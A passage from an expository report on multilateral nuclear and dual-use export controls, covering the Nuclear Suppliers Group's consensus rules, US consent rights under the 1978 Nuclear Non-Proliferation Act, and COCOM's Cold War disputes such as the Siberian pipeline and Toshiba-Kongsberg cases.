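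India is still collecting endorsements for its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Further endorsements are unlikely to help while China objects. Between 2016 and 2018 India joined the three other main export control groups, which cover missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms. China belongs to none of them, so it could not block India's entry.

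The two decisions on India show that a consensus rule can be unequal in practice, because every member's objection has the same formal force but some members can sustain one for longer. New Zealand and Ireland held out against the waiver for only a few weeks under pressure from the United States, a friendly superpower. China has held out against India's membership for a decade. Its caution is partly reasonable from the group's point of view, since a new member gets its own veto, and India could use it to keep Pakistan out indefinitely if it joined first.

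### Meetings and lists since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put most of the group's members at odds with one of its founders. The group still held a plenary every year from 2022 to 2025, in Warsaw, Buenos Aires, Rio de Janeiro and Cape Town. But *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that on several occasions since 2022 members could not agree on a public statement afterwards, even though these statements mostly repeat earlier ones.

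The group marked its fiftieth anniversary at its Cape Town meeting in July 2025. The public result was a short document, *Chair’s Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025), which reported that members had reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines and "exchanged perspectives" on the geopolitical environment. It does not mention India or changes to the lists.

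Members did agree on list changes, however. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the group's Argentine chair at the treaty's review conference in May 2026, said in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that members had changed both lists after the plenaries of 2023, 2024 and 2025. They had also finished a five-year review of their rules on enrichment technology, left those rules unchanged, and recently agreed to update the group's public description of itself.

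This is probably compatible with SIPRI's finding that Russia vetoes new list items, because a member can block a new entry and still let technicians correct an old one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Chair's Corner* describes the 2023 changes as proposals to "clarify and update" the lists, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* calls the changes that the export control groups made in 2025 incremental. SIPRI's examples of blocked proposals come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia's veto has done more visible harm, so it is unclear how much the veto has weakened the nuclear lists. Nuclear technology also changes more slowly than electronics, so a stalled list takes longer to become a serious problem.

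### The right in Article IV

Developing states make the main complaint against the nuclear groups, and they base it on the same treaty that the suppliers cite. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. It also commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. States in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, argue that the suppliers ration this right. Critics call the group a cartel because its members write the conditions in private and the buyers have no vote. The Movement wants all states to negotiate the rules together.

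Suppliers reply that Article IV ties the right to the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. The United States has argued that a supplier may therefore judge whether a sale fits the treaty's purpose. Suppliers also argue that controls make trade possible, because a government is more willing to let its companies sell a reactor if it trusts the buyer's assurances.

There is little evidence on which side is right. In a 2022 document the group wrote that few parties to the treaty had been refused listed items, and that almost all refusals had concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. But the group doesn't collect or publish figures on licences, as Maletta and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't check this claim. The European Union does publish some figures. Its members issued 813 refusals for dual-use goods of all kinds in 2022, worth 0.04 per cent of the EU's total exports of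 goods. That percentage is low partly because most of those exports never needed a licence. It also leaves out sales that companies did not pursue because they expected a refusal.

Studies of why countries succeed or fail in building nuclear power support the suppliers better. They mostly cite domestic politics and money, and tend not to mention export controls as a cause of failure. Trade data also show that countries with export controls trade more in high-technology goods, though countries that trade heavily in such goods have more reason to adopt controls.

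The complaint about double standards is harder to answer. Pakistan has long objected to India's special treatment. Countries that joined the treaty gave up nuclear weapons and accepted full-scope safeguards to buy reactors, but India got reactors and kept its weapons.

Some members share the developing states' view. Opening the Cape Town plenary, South Africa's foreign minister urged the group to resist "unwarranted restrictions and conditionalities, particularly on developing countries" (Lamola, 2025, *Nuclear Suppliers Group Plenary meeting*).

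### How review conferences have treated the Zangger Committee

The treaty's parties meet about every five years to review it. Most of them are buyers, so how they treat the Zangger Committee is a fair measure of how far buyers accept a list that suppliers wrote. The table draws on the committee's own 2026 working paper, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces.

| Conference | What the parties agreed about the committee |
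|---|---|
| 1975 | Final document noted the suppliers' requirements without naming the committee |
| 1980 | No final document |
| 1985 | Final document supported updating the list as technology advanced, again without the name |
| 1990 | No final document, but a main committee named it and urged all states to adopt its requirements |
| 1995 | A working group named it and invited states to consider applying its rules |
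| 2000 | Final document referred to the list and asked that supplier arrangements be transparent and not hamper peaceful uses |
| 2005 | No agreed text |
| 2010 | Final document encouraged states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" |
| 2015 and 2022 | No agreed text, only papers by the chair of a main committee |

No final document in the table names the Zangger Committee. Only texts from smaller bodies named it, in 1990 and 1995, and the wording weakened from urging states to adopt the committee's rules to inviting them to consider doing so. A draft that named the committee failed in 2000, although the committee blames this on a link to unrelated disputes. The parties have thus accepted the committee's list in practice but avoided endorsing the committee itself. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus document, according to Gujarat Samachar's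 *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*.

### The votes at the United Nations

Since 2021 China has brought resolutions on "peaceful uses" to the UN General Assembly that criticise undue restrictions on technology. The Assembly adopted the first by 78 votes to 53, the second in 2022 by 94 to 53, and the third in 2024 by 105 to 53. Five members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group voted for all three: China, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and South Africa. Brazil abstained in 2022 and voted in favour in 2024, just after it had chaired the group. Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against.

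Resentment of the nuclear group has grown less than these numbers suggest. The resolutions also cover chemical and biological technology, and China won support through diplomacy, including a September 2024 declaration in which African governments promised to back the next resolution. Several governments believe that China's real target is the American controls on chips. The changes in the text fit that view, since the 2024 version added a complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" but softened the demands on the supplier groups. The 2022 version said the groups should be open to all states, while the 2024 version said only that they should be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates".

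### Do suppliers obey a rule they wrote themselves?

A common argument for consensus is that governments obey a rule more willingly if they helped to write it. Brazil's case supports this. Brazil refuses to sign an Additional Protocol, which it considers an unfair burden while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. In 2011, when the group's members made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, they allowed a regional inspection arrangement as an alternative, apparently with the one between Brazil and Argentina in mind. This weakened the condition, but Brazil could accept it and went on to chair the group.

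The sales to India and Pakistan count against the argument that governments keep rules they helped write. Russia helped adopt the full-scope rule in 1992 and used a doubtful exception to it within nine years. The United States had wanted the rule since the 1970s and then led the campaign to waive it. China, which did not help write the rule, accepted it on joining and also found a way round it. Having written a rule seems to affect how a government explains a sale more than whether it makes one. Russia and China each claimed that an exception covered their case instead of rejecting the rule, which made it easier for the other members to go on applying it.

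Many states also follow lists they had no say in. In 2015 the group's chair reported that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists. A 2004 Security Council resolution obliges every state to control such exports, and copying an existing list is far easier than writing one. Even Pakistan has told the IAEA that it follows the group's guidelines.

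## The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 and consent rights

On 10 March 1978, two months after the London group sent its guidelines to the IAEA, President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The Act made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports, although France had not yet accepted them. It also gave the US government a say over what other countries did with American fuel years after they had bought it.

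The American position in the nuclear market was strong but already weakening. Until 1971 the United States had supplied about 90 per cent of the reactors in the Western world and dominated the market for their fuel, according to Squassoni's *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act*. In 1974, however, the US Atomic Energy Commission realised that its enrichment plants could not meet demand, so it stopped signing long-term contracts and made some existing ones conditional. This gave France and West Germany another reason to develop their own fuel technology and sell it abroad, according to Sarkar's *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (2019). France's share of nuclear plant exports to non-communist countries rose from 5.5 per cent in the late 1960s to 18 per cent in the late 1970s, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent.

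### What the law required

The U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* required non-nuclear-weapon states to have full-scope safeguards in order to buy American reactors, fuel or sensitive technology. The condition applied to licence applications filed more than 18 months after the law passed, and to earlier applications if the first export would come at least 24 months after passage. The president could waive the condition if refusing an export would seriously harm American security or non-proliferation aims, but Congress then had 60 days to overrule him.

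Buyers also had to grant the United States consent rights, which meant they needed American approval before transferring nuclear material to another country, enriching it or reprocessing it. New cooperation agreements had to extend this to foreign material used in American equipment, so a country that used Russian fuel in an American reactor would still need American permission to reprocess that fuel. If a buyer tested a nuclear device or ended its safeguards agreement, the United States could demand back the material and equipment it had supplied, along with any plutonium that came from them.

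American control thus followed the origin of the goods, as it does under the foreign direct product rule, but it depended on a promise by the buyer's government in a cooperation agreement. Many existing agreements lacked some of these promises. Congress left these agreements in force but told the president to start renegotiating them immediately.

The United States used export licences to press its partners to renegotiate. A partner whose agreement lacked the required consent rights could lose its supplies after 30 days unless it agreed to talks. Agreeing gave it another 23 months, and the president could then extend the deadline for a "group of nations" by a year at a time. The law does not name the group, but the clause suited Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community.

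Another clause dealt with rival suppliers by ending US nuclear exports to any country that agreed to transfer reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, unless the president granted a waiver. This is the penalty that A announces to keep C from selling in the earlier example of three suppliers. Congress also wanted to offer rewards, including an international fuel authority and a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries with good records. Thirty years later, Squassoni found that nobody had pursued these plans successfully.

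### One fuel rod, from enrichment to reprocessing

Suppose a utility in a non-nuclear-weapon state buys enough American uranium for one fuel rod, about 2 kilograms. Its government has signed an agreement on the 1978 terms but does not have advance consent, which is American permission for a whole programme of reprocessing, given before any particular request. The table shows what happens to the rod.

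| Step | American approval? |
|---|---|
| A US plant enriches the uranium to 4 per cent, and an exporter ships it | Yes, an export licence |
| A factory in the buyer's country makes the uranium into pellets and seals them in a rod | No, but the buyer would need approval to enrich it further or send it to a factory in another country |
| The rod spends several years in the reactor | No |
| The used rod cools in a pool | No, as long as nobody cuts it open |
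| The utility ships the rod to a reprocessing plant in France | Yes |
| The French plant dissolves the rod and separates about 20 grams of plutonium | Yes |
| The plutonium returns to the buyer's country | Yes |
| The utility stores the plutonium | Yes, for the storage site |
| A factory mixes the plutonium into new fuel | Yes |
| The new fuel goes into a reactor and produces more plutonium | No, but the same rules cover the new plutonium |

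Foreign utilities need most of the US approvals long after they buy the fuel. A utility may have owned a fuel rod for ten years by the time it wants to reprocess it, and the United States then has nothing left to withhold from that sale. US leverage comes mainly from the next delivery of fuel, so a consent right gives Washington less influence once the buyer has other suppliers.

The US Secretary of Energy decides on reprocessing requests, with the agreement of the Secretary of State. For a new plant, both must judge that reprocessing would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Their "foremost consideration" must be whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. This test is stricter than that of the IAEA, which aims to detect a diversion within the time it takes to convert the material for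 a weapon. For separated plutonium, that may be only a few weeks. For plants that had reprocessed power-reactor fuel before 1978, the Secretary of Energy only had to "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions.

### Tarapur

India was the law's first test. In a 1963 agreement, the United States agreed to supply low-enriched uranium for the two reactors at Tarapur for 30 years, and India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there. India refused the full-scope safeguards that the 1978 law required.

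In June 1980 India was waiting for about 38 tons of fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, had rejected two applications to ship it because they did not meet the 1978 Act's requirements. The U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), a record of hearings on the case, shows that India also had leverage. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford University, testified that the used fuel from India's Tarapur nuclear plant contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. India held that it could do as it liked with this plutonium if American deliveries stopped. Rowen called the plutonium "a kind of hostage" and thought that paying a blackmailer was generally a bad idea. Senator John Glenn, one of the Act's main sponsors, warned that if the United States made an exception for India, it would be extremely difficult to refuse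 any other country.

Warren Christopher, the Deputy Secretary of State, saw the same threat as a reason to approve the exports. He argued that if the United States refused, India would probably consider itself free of its obligations and might then reprocess the fuel. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Carter overrode the commission that month, two years after signing the law, and Congress let the exports go ahead.

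By April 1981 only one of the two shipments had arrived. In the debate recorded in the Parliament of India's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said that the United States could not apply a 1978 law retroactively to a 1963 agreement that had the force of a treaty. American officials had told his delegation that they were bound by US law, and had suggested an "amicable termination" of the agreement.

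France took over as Tarapur's supplier in 1982, with American approval, and China and Russia later followed. Squassoni notes that the reactors never had to stop for lack of fuel. The cutoff did not persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards, but the fears about Tarapur's plutonium did not come true, and the plant was still under IAEA safeguards when Russia agreed to supply it in 2000. Washington probably accepted French supply because India had less reason to abandon its commitments while the plant had a reliable supplier.

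India did run short of uranium later, when it needed fuel for its other reactors. Squassoni attributes the shortage to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 decision on full-scope safeguards. According to Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*, India's power reactors needed about 430 tons of natural uranium a year around 2010 to run at 80 per cent of capacity. The country produced about 300 tons, of which its weapons reactors and enrichment plants needed 45. Slow domestic mining must have contributed, but the group's rule seems to have hurt India more than the American cutoff did, because no other supplier was openly filling the gap.

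India also remembered the cutoff when it negotiated a new agreement with the United States after 2005. It insisted on American help in building a fuel reserve and in finding other suppliers if the United States ever stopped deliveries again.

### Euratom waits until 1995

Euratom had more bargaining power than India. Its members had two enrichment ventures of their own, Urenco and the French-led Eurodif. Its existing agreement with the United States was valid until the end of 1995 and did not require American consent for reprocessing inside the Community. The new law called for the Europeans to give the United States a veto it had never had over some of their largest nuclear plants.

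Euratom missed the 30-day deadline for agreeing to talks, and American fuel exports to it stopped briefly in 1978. Exports resumed once it agreed to talks, but these produced no new agreement for years. From 1980 to 1995, successive presidents used the yearly extension to keep exports going. No president was willing to carry out the law's threat to end the trade with close allies who could buy elsewhere.

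The deadlock ended as the old agreement was about to expire. In November 1995, President Clinton sent Congress a new agreement, which took effect in 1996. According to *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019), it contains no consent right over reprocessing. It authorises reprocessing for 30 years at any plant that Euratom designates. The Europeans therefore kept the freedom to reprocess that they had refused to give up in 1978. Harvey points out that the United States did obtain a right to end the agreement and take back its material if a member used that material in a nuclear test.

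### Japan and the Tokai plant

Japan's dispute with the United States began before the 1978 Act. In 1977 Japan was ready to start up its first large reprocessing plant, at Tokai. It imported nearly all its energy and wanted to get more out of each ton of uranium. But its fuel came from the United States, and under their existing agreement both governments had to be satisfied with the safeguards before Japan could reprocess it. President Carter wanted to discourage even allies from using plutonium as fuel.

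In September 1977, after months of argument, the United States and Japan agreed that the Tokai plant could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years. More short-term approvals followed, so Japan could run the plant but had to keep asking the United States for permission.

President Reagan changed the policy in July 1981, when he announced that the United States would not obstruct reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it posed no proliferation risk. A year later, the State Department offered Japan and Euratom long-term approvals. Sweden and Norway were the first to benefit, in 1984. For 30 years they could send used fuel to one named plant in France and one in Britain without requesting US approval each time, but they would still need consent to bring the plutonium home.

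The agreement that Reagan sent to Congress in November 1987 let Japan reprocess American-origin fuel on its own territory for as long as the agreement lasted, including at plants it had not yet built. The United States could suspend its consent only in "the most extreme circumstances".

The agreement met strong opposition in Washington. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it did not satisfy the timely-warning test, because nobody could predict technology, safeguards and political relations over 30 years. The administration had based its judgment on technical and political factors, including Japan's record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Department also opposed the agreement. In March 1988 the Senate nevertheless rejected a resolution against it by 53 votes to 30.

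### Did the United States give its control away?

Greenberg argues that three administrations systematically dismantled the law's controls on reprocessing between 1978 and 1996. In his reading, Congress required "prior approval" so that officials would examine each request when it arrived. An agreement that approves all reprocessing for 30 years has much the same effect as one that never mentions approval. The executive branch held that it was exercising its consent right in advance. The courts never settled the question. In 1985 a judge dismissed a challenge to the Swedish and Norwegian agreements as a political matter, and Greenberg accepts that a court today would probably side with the government, since Congress has let such agreements stand for decades.

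He is convincing about what happened to Japan and Euratom, which accounted for most of the reprocessing that the law could have restrained. His legal case is less certain, because Congress also stated in the law that it did not mean to prohibit reprocessing "permanently or unconditionally". If the United States had refused consent year after year, it might also have lost these customers and its remaining influence with them.

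In 2010 India, whose 1974 nuclear test had been a main reason for the 1978 law, joined Japan and Euratom in receiving advance US consent to reprocess American-origin fuel. The consent covers two new plants under IAEA safeguards. If either side suspends the arrangement for more than six months, the two must discuss compensation for the harm to India's economy. Harvey finds no such term in the Japanese or European agreement.

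The case for the law rests on its safeguards condition. Squassoni writes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's adoption of the same condition in 1992 can be seen as a major success of the law. It is hard to say how much credit the law deserves, because France dropped its opposition for its own reasons and Squassoni herself says the other suppliers moved only after the shock of Iraq's weapons programme. But the United States had by then applied the condition for more than a decade, which probably helped make it normal practice.

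Greenberg and Squassoni judge different parts of the law, so both can be right. Once rival suppliers had adopted the safeguards condition, it no longer put American exporters at a disadvantage. The United States still negotiated the right to approve reprocessing with each customer separately, and the customers with the most alternatives obtained the best terms.

### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

South Korea has had fewer alternatives. By 2010 it was already asking for permission to reprocess American-origin fuel, mainly to reduce the volume of waste it had to store. Harvey predicted that the Indian agreement would make a refusal harder to defend, since South Korea was an ally and a treaty member in good standing.

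President Lee Jae Myung took up the issue at a summit with President Trump in October 2025. Formal negotiations to carry out the summit's agreements began in Seoul on 2 June 2026, according to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026). The negotiations cover wider rights to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* (유, 2026) reports that by mid-July the talks on these rights were in difficulty and moving much more slowly than expected. The two governments were still discussing changes to their cooperation agreement in September, according to *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (The Korea Times, 2026).

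Saudi Arabia has moved faster, although its negotiations also took years. On 22 July 2026 the United States announced a cooperation agreement with the kingdom, and World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026) reported that the two energy ministers had also signed a bilateral safeguards agreement. The Straits Times' *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal* (2026) reported that the terms allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium. De Guzman's *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (2026) was more cautious, saying that details were sparse and that the deal could open the way to enrichment. Either version departs from American policy towards the neighbouring United Arab Emirates, which promised to forgo enrichment and reprocessing before signing its own agreement.

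Within days, a Korea Times editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), argued that the Saudi terms strengthened South Korea's claim to better ones. Harvey had expected the same complaint after the Indian agreement. Each exception gives the next customer an argument for its own, much as Glenn warned in 1980.

The Saudi agreement also shows how much consent has become a matter for the president. The day after the agreement was signed, Trump said that its fate would depend on Saudi recognition of Israel, a condition with no basis in the 1978 law. Congress can still block a cooperation agreement, but since 1985 it has needed a resolution that the president can veto. The original law let the two houses reject an agreement without his approval. On 3 December 2026, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would come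 into force later that month, although the next Congress could still make it difficult to carry out.

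## COCOM: unanimous lists with American pressure behind them

COCOM made decisions by consensus, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the United States also claimed the right to require American licenses for many of its allies' exports, much as it claimed consent rights over foreign reactor fuel. The two systems ran side by side for decades, and the members' worst quarrels were about American licensing.

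### A gentlemen's agreement

The United States, Britain and France first agreed on the general direction of an embargo on the communist countries, then secretly approached other European governments. Some doubted that the embargo was legal, and others wanted to stay neutral. The members completed the framework in November 1949. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that they had ever put it in writing. The office described a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow licensing rules that the members adopted unanimously. COCOM began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members. West Germany joined that year and Japan in 1953.

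The members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. The much-disputed industrial list had three levels. Members agreed not to sell goods on the first level unless the others approved an exception. They could sell second-level goods in limited quantities, and third-level goods if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

Every COCOM member had a veto over additions, removals and exceptions. Any ally could therefore block an item the United States wanted to add, but the United States could also keep an item on the list after every ally wanted it removed. In 1987 an American expert panel supported unanimity for additions but not for removals. It argued in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that one objection could force the other members to give "lip service" to controls they no longer believed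 in and might enforce laxly.

COCOM could not punish anyone, so each government enforced the lists through its own law. A government could claim a national interest and approve a sale that the others had refused, although a State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years. Governments more often kept awkward cases out of COCOM, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

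American money held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. But no president carried out the threat, and by 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid. The threat lost its force in the same way as the penalty in the earlier example of three suppliers.

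Some American officials had wanted to push harder. In 1950 the Secretary of Commerce urged the administration to drop its emphasis on voluntary agreement. The ambassador in London warned that trying to "dragoon" the Europeans would cause resentment and could damage military cooperation, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *US Tech Export Controls on China*.

The allies stayed after the aid had shrunk, partly because COCOM was useful to them. Japan, for example, could cite the list when China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell ships or machinery with military uses. The embargo had also become narrower. The list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, but fell to 118 by July 1958. It had 149 items in 1976.

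### Exceptions during détente

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked COCOM for an exception. Representatives of all the members considered these requests every week. The requests multiplied in the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that exceptions reached the thousands annually. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures, in the table below, are somewhat lower, and imply that the members approved only about 500 a year from 1971 to 1973.

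| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 |

The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Computers made up 63 per cent of the 1977 total, and American firms were often the preferred suppliers. The United States had the strictest national controls of any member and asked for the most exceptions.

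Over the four years in the table, the members refused 101 requests, or about 2 per cent, and none of these came from the United States. In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed. It also took the longest to answer. COCOM's rules called for a decision within 18 days, but the American review involved so many departments that it could rarely meet the deadline. Some allies suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help its own exporters.

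The figures don't prove this, because American officials had already screened their own firms' requests before sending them to Paris. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that the United States used the process for unfair commercial advantage and found none. French officials thought all the members sought such an advantage by objecting to a rival's sale until their own firms could make the same product.

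Some exceptions may have done harm. The Nixon administration allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell machines for making precision ball bearings to the Soviet Union, and Lind and Mastanduno write that the machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the members agreed to stop requesting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

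### American licences for allied goods

The Commerce Department kept control of American goods and technology after they left the country. A French firm that bought a controlled American machine needed a new American licence to resell it, just as an American firm would. To sell the machine to the Soviet Union, it might need permission from the French government, an exception from COCOM and an American re-export licence.

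These licences could depend on American foreign policy as well as on the technology. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He changed his mind in April 1979, but a French firm eventually won the contract. German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that licensing decisions should not depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union.

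No other member had re-export rules like these. In 1983 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported the rules, argued that Washington would not need them if the allies effectively controlled re-exports themselves, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The National Academies' panel replied to this kind of argument that officials in Washington were unlikely to prevent a questionable sale from a distance if the country's own government could not. The allies also made equally advanced goods, which the American rules did not cover.

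The panel's second point is stronger, and the evidence on compliance supports it. Foreign firms in COCOM countries often ignored the American rules, especially when a product contained little American content. The National Academies (1991) later reported that nearly all the Europeans who met an American delegation thought their own country's controls were adequate and the American ones were an unnecessary intrusion.

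The United States relied more on rewards with neutral countries. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the goods on COCOM's lists, and other countries outside the group were convenient for transshipment. Washington offered easier licences to governments that controlled re-exports of COCOM goods, but the 1987 panel found that most countries outside COCOM still refused to control goods they made themselves. By late 1990 Switzerland and Finland had received all but one of the privileges on offer, according to the National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991).

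### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry natural gas from Siberia to Western Europe. It planned to sell an extra 40 billion cubic metres a year, which would triple its exports to the region, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The Reagan administration feared that Western Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas and equipment orders. European governments wanted an alternative to Middle Eastern oil and work for their factories, and they thought trade would make the Soviet Union behave more responsibly.

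When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible and restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to it. This immediately affected AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, which were building compressor equipment with parts from the American company General Electric. A second Congressional Research Service (1982) paper explains that only one European licensee, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, could make the rotors itself. This made it the obvious source of replacements.

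On 22 June 1982 the administration moved to close that gap. Its new rules required American permission for sales to the Soviet Union of three kinds of oil and gas equipment:

- American machinery and parts that were already abroad;
- goods of any origin, if the seller was a foreign company that Americans owned or controlled;
- foreign products made from American technical data, if the maker paid royalties to an American firm or had agreed to follow US export rules.

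The third category followed the same idea as the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. The rules also applied to contracts firms had already signed.

In a formal legal protest on 12 August, the European Community (1982) argued that international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do, and that the new rules fitted neither principle. A company incorporated in France was French even if Americans owned it, and goods and technology "do not have any nationality". Washington could not easily claim self-defence, because it had issued the rules under its foreign policy powers rather than its national security powers. The Community also pointed out that American law barred US companies from joining other countries' boycotts.

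The best American argument was that the European firms had promised in their licence agreements to follow US export rules. The Community replied that a private contract could not give one government authority over another's territory. This was a reasonable answer to the legal claim, but it did not help the firms, which still needed General Electric's parts and technology.

The dispute was also about fairness. The United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, and a British minister told the House of Lords that it was "quite inequitable" to do so while the allies bore the cost of the pipeline sanctions. In Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, a member adds that unemployment in Clydebank, where John Brown had its works, was close to 20 per cent. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan's, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend".

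France ordered its companies to honour their contracts, and Britain used its legal powers to require the same. West Germany and Italy also told their firms to go ahead. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* reported that the Europeans were looking for ways to defeat or get round the sanctions. In late August a Soviet freighter left France with equipment from Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company. Washington banned Dresser France and another French firm, Creusot-Loire, from buying any American goods or services.

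On 9 September another freighter left Glasgow with six John Brown turbines built with rotors and blades from General Electric, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982). Two members of Reagan's cabinet had argued for a lighter penalty this time, limited to oil and gas technology. An administration official said that a full ban could destroy the firm and that the British were good allies.

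Reagan lifted both the December and the June measures in November. In a written answer (Hansard, 1982), Thatcher welcomed the decision, saying it would free John Brown and other companies from "heavy penalties". The sanctions had therefore hurt the firms without stopping the exports. European governments had left their companies with no legal way to obey Washington, and the US government was unwilling to ruin its allies' companies. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union.

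Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, write that the episode "poisoned the well" for many years, because the allies became suspicious of American motives even when Washington raised genuine COCOM concerns. It also encouraged laws that forbade companies to comply with another country's extraterritorial controls. But the consensus system became stronger over the same period, because the allies were willing to agree on a stricter common list even as they rejected American jurisdiction over their companies. Between 1982 and 1985, COCOM's members added machine tools, robotics, software and chipmaking equipment to the list. They also settled a ten-year argument about computers by tightening controls on advanced models and releasing simpler ones.

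### Milling machines for Leningrad

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied their computer controls. COCOM's list clearly covered this equipment, so the sellers misdescribed it. According to Galeev and Sastry, the Norwegian licence papers listed spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ones listed older machines that COCOM did not control. The suppliers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

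A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023) repeats an estimate that the United States might have to spend as much as $8 billion on new tracking equipment.

Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar machines in breach of COCOM's rules. The French government later defended those sales, saying the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, détente had been in fashion and COCOM "did not work very well". As in the earlier example of three suppliers, refusing to sell looked pointless once another supplier was selling.

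The affair became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers in front of the Capitol, and Japanese television showed the scene repeatedly for months. In 1988 Congress imposed three-year bans on imports from Toshiba Machine and its Norwegian partner, and on US government contracts with both firms and Toshiba itself. The Attorney General could now seek damages from foreign companies whose illegal sales harmed American defences.

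This response was unusually harsh. Galeev and Sastry list other serious cases that brought no comparable punishment, including the smuggling of semiconductor equipment in the late 1970s and the diversion of VAX computers in 1983. They attribute the severity partly to American fear of Japanese competition. The French sales that had helped persuade Toshiba Machine to sell drew no such penalties.

Historians disagree about the effect on policy. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the affair ended any serious consideration of looser controls under Reagan. Marks thinks the loosening continued, and the 1988 law partly supports this view, because it also removed some licence requirements for trade between COCOM members. The members set up a working group in January 1988 to bring their licensing and enforcement up to a common standard.

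The Toshiba penalties, unlike the pipeline sanctions, punished a breach of rules that Japan and Norway had helped to make. That probably made the penalties easier for the two governments to accept, although the companies' guilt was also much clearer.

### How much did the embargo slow the Soviet Union?

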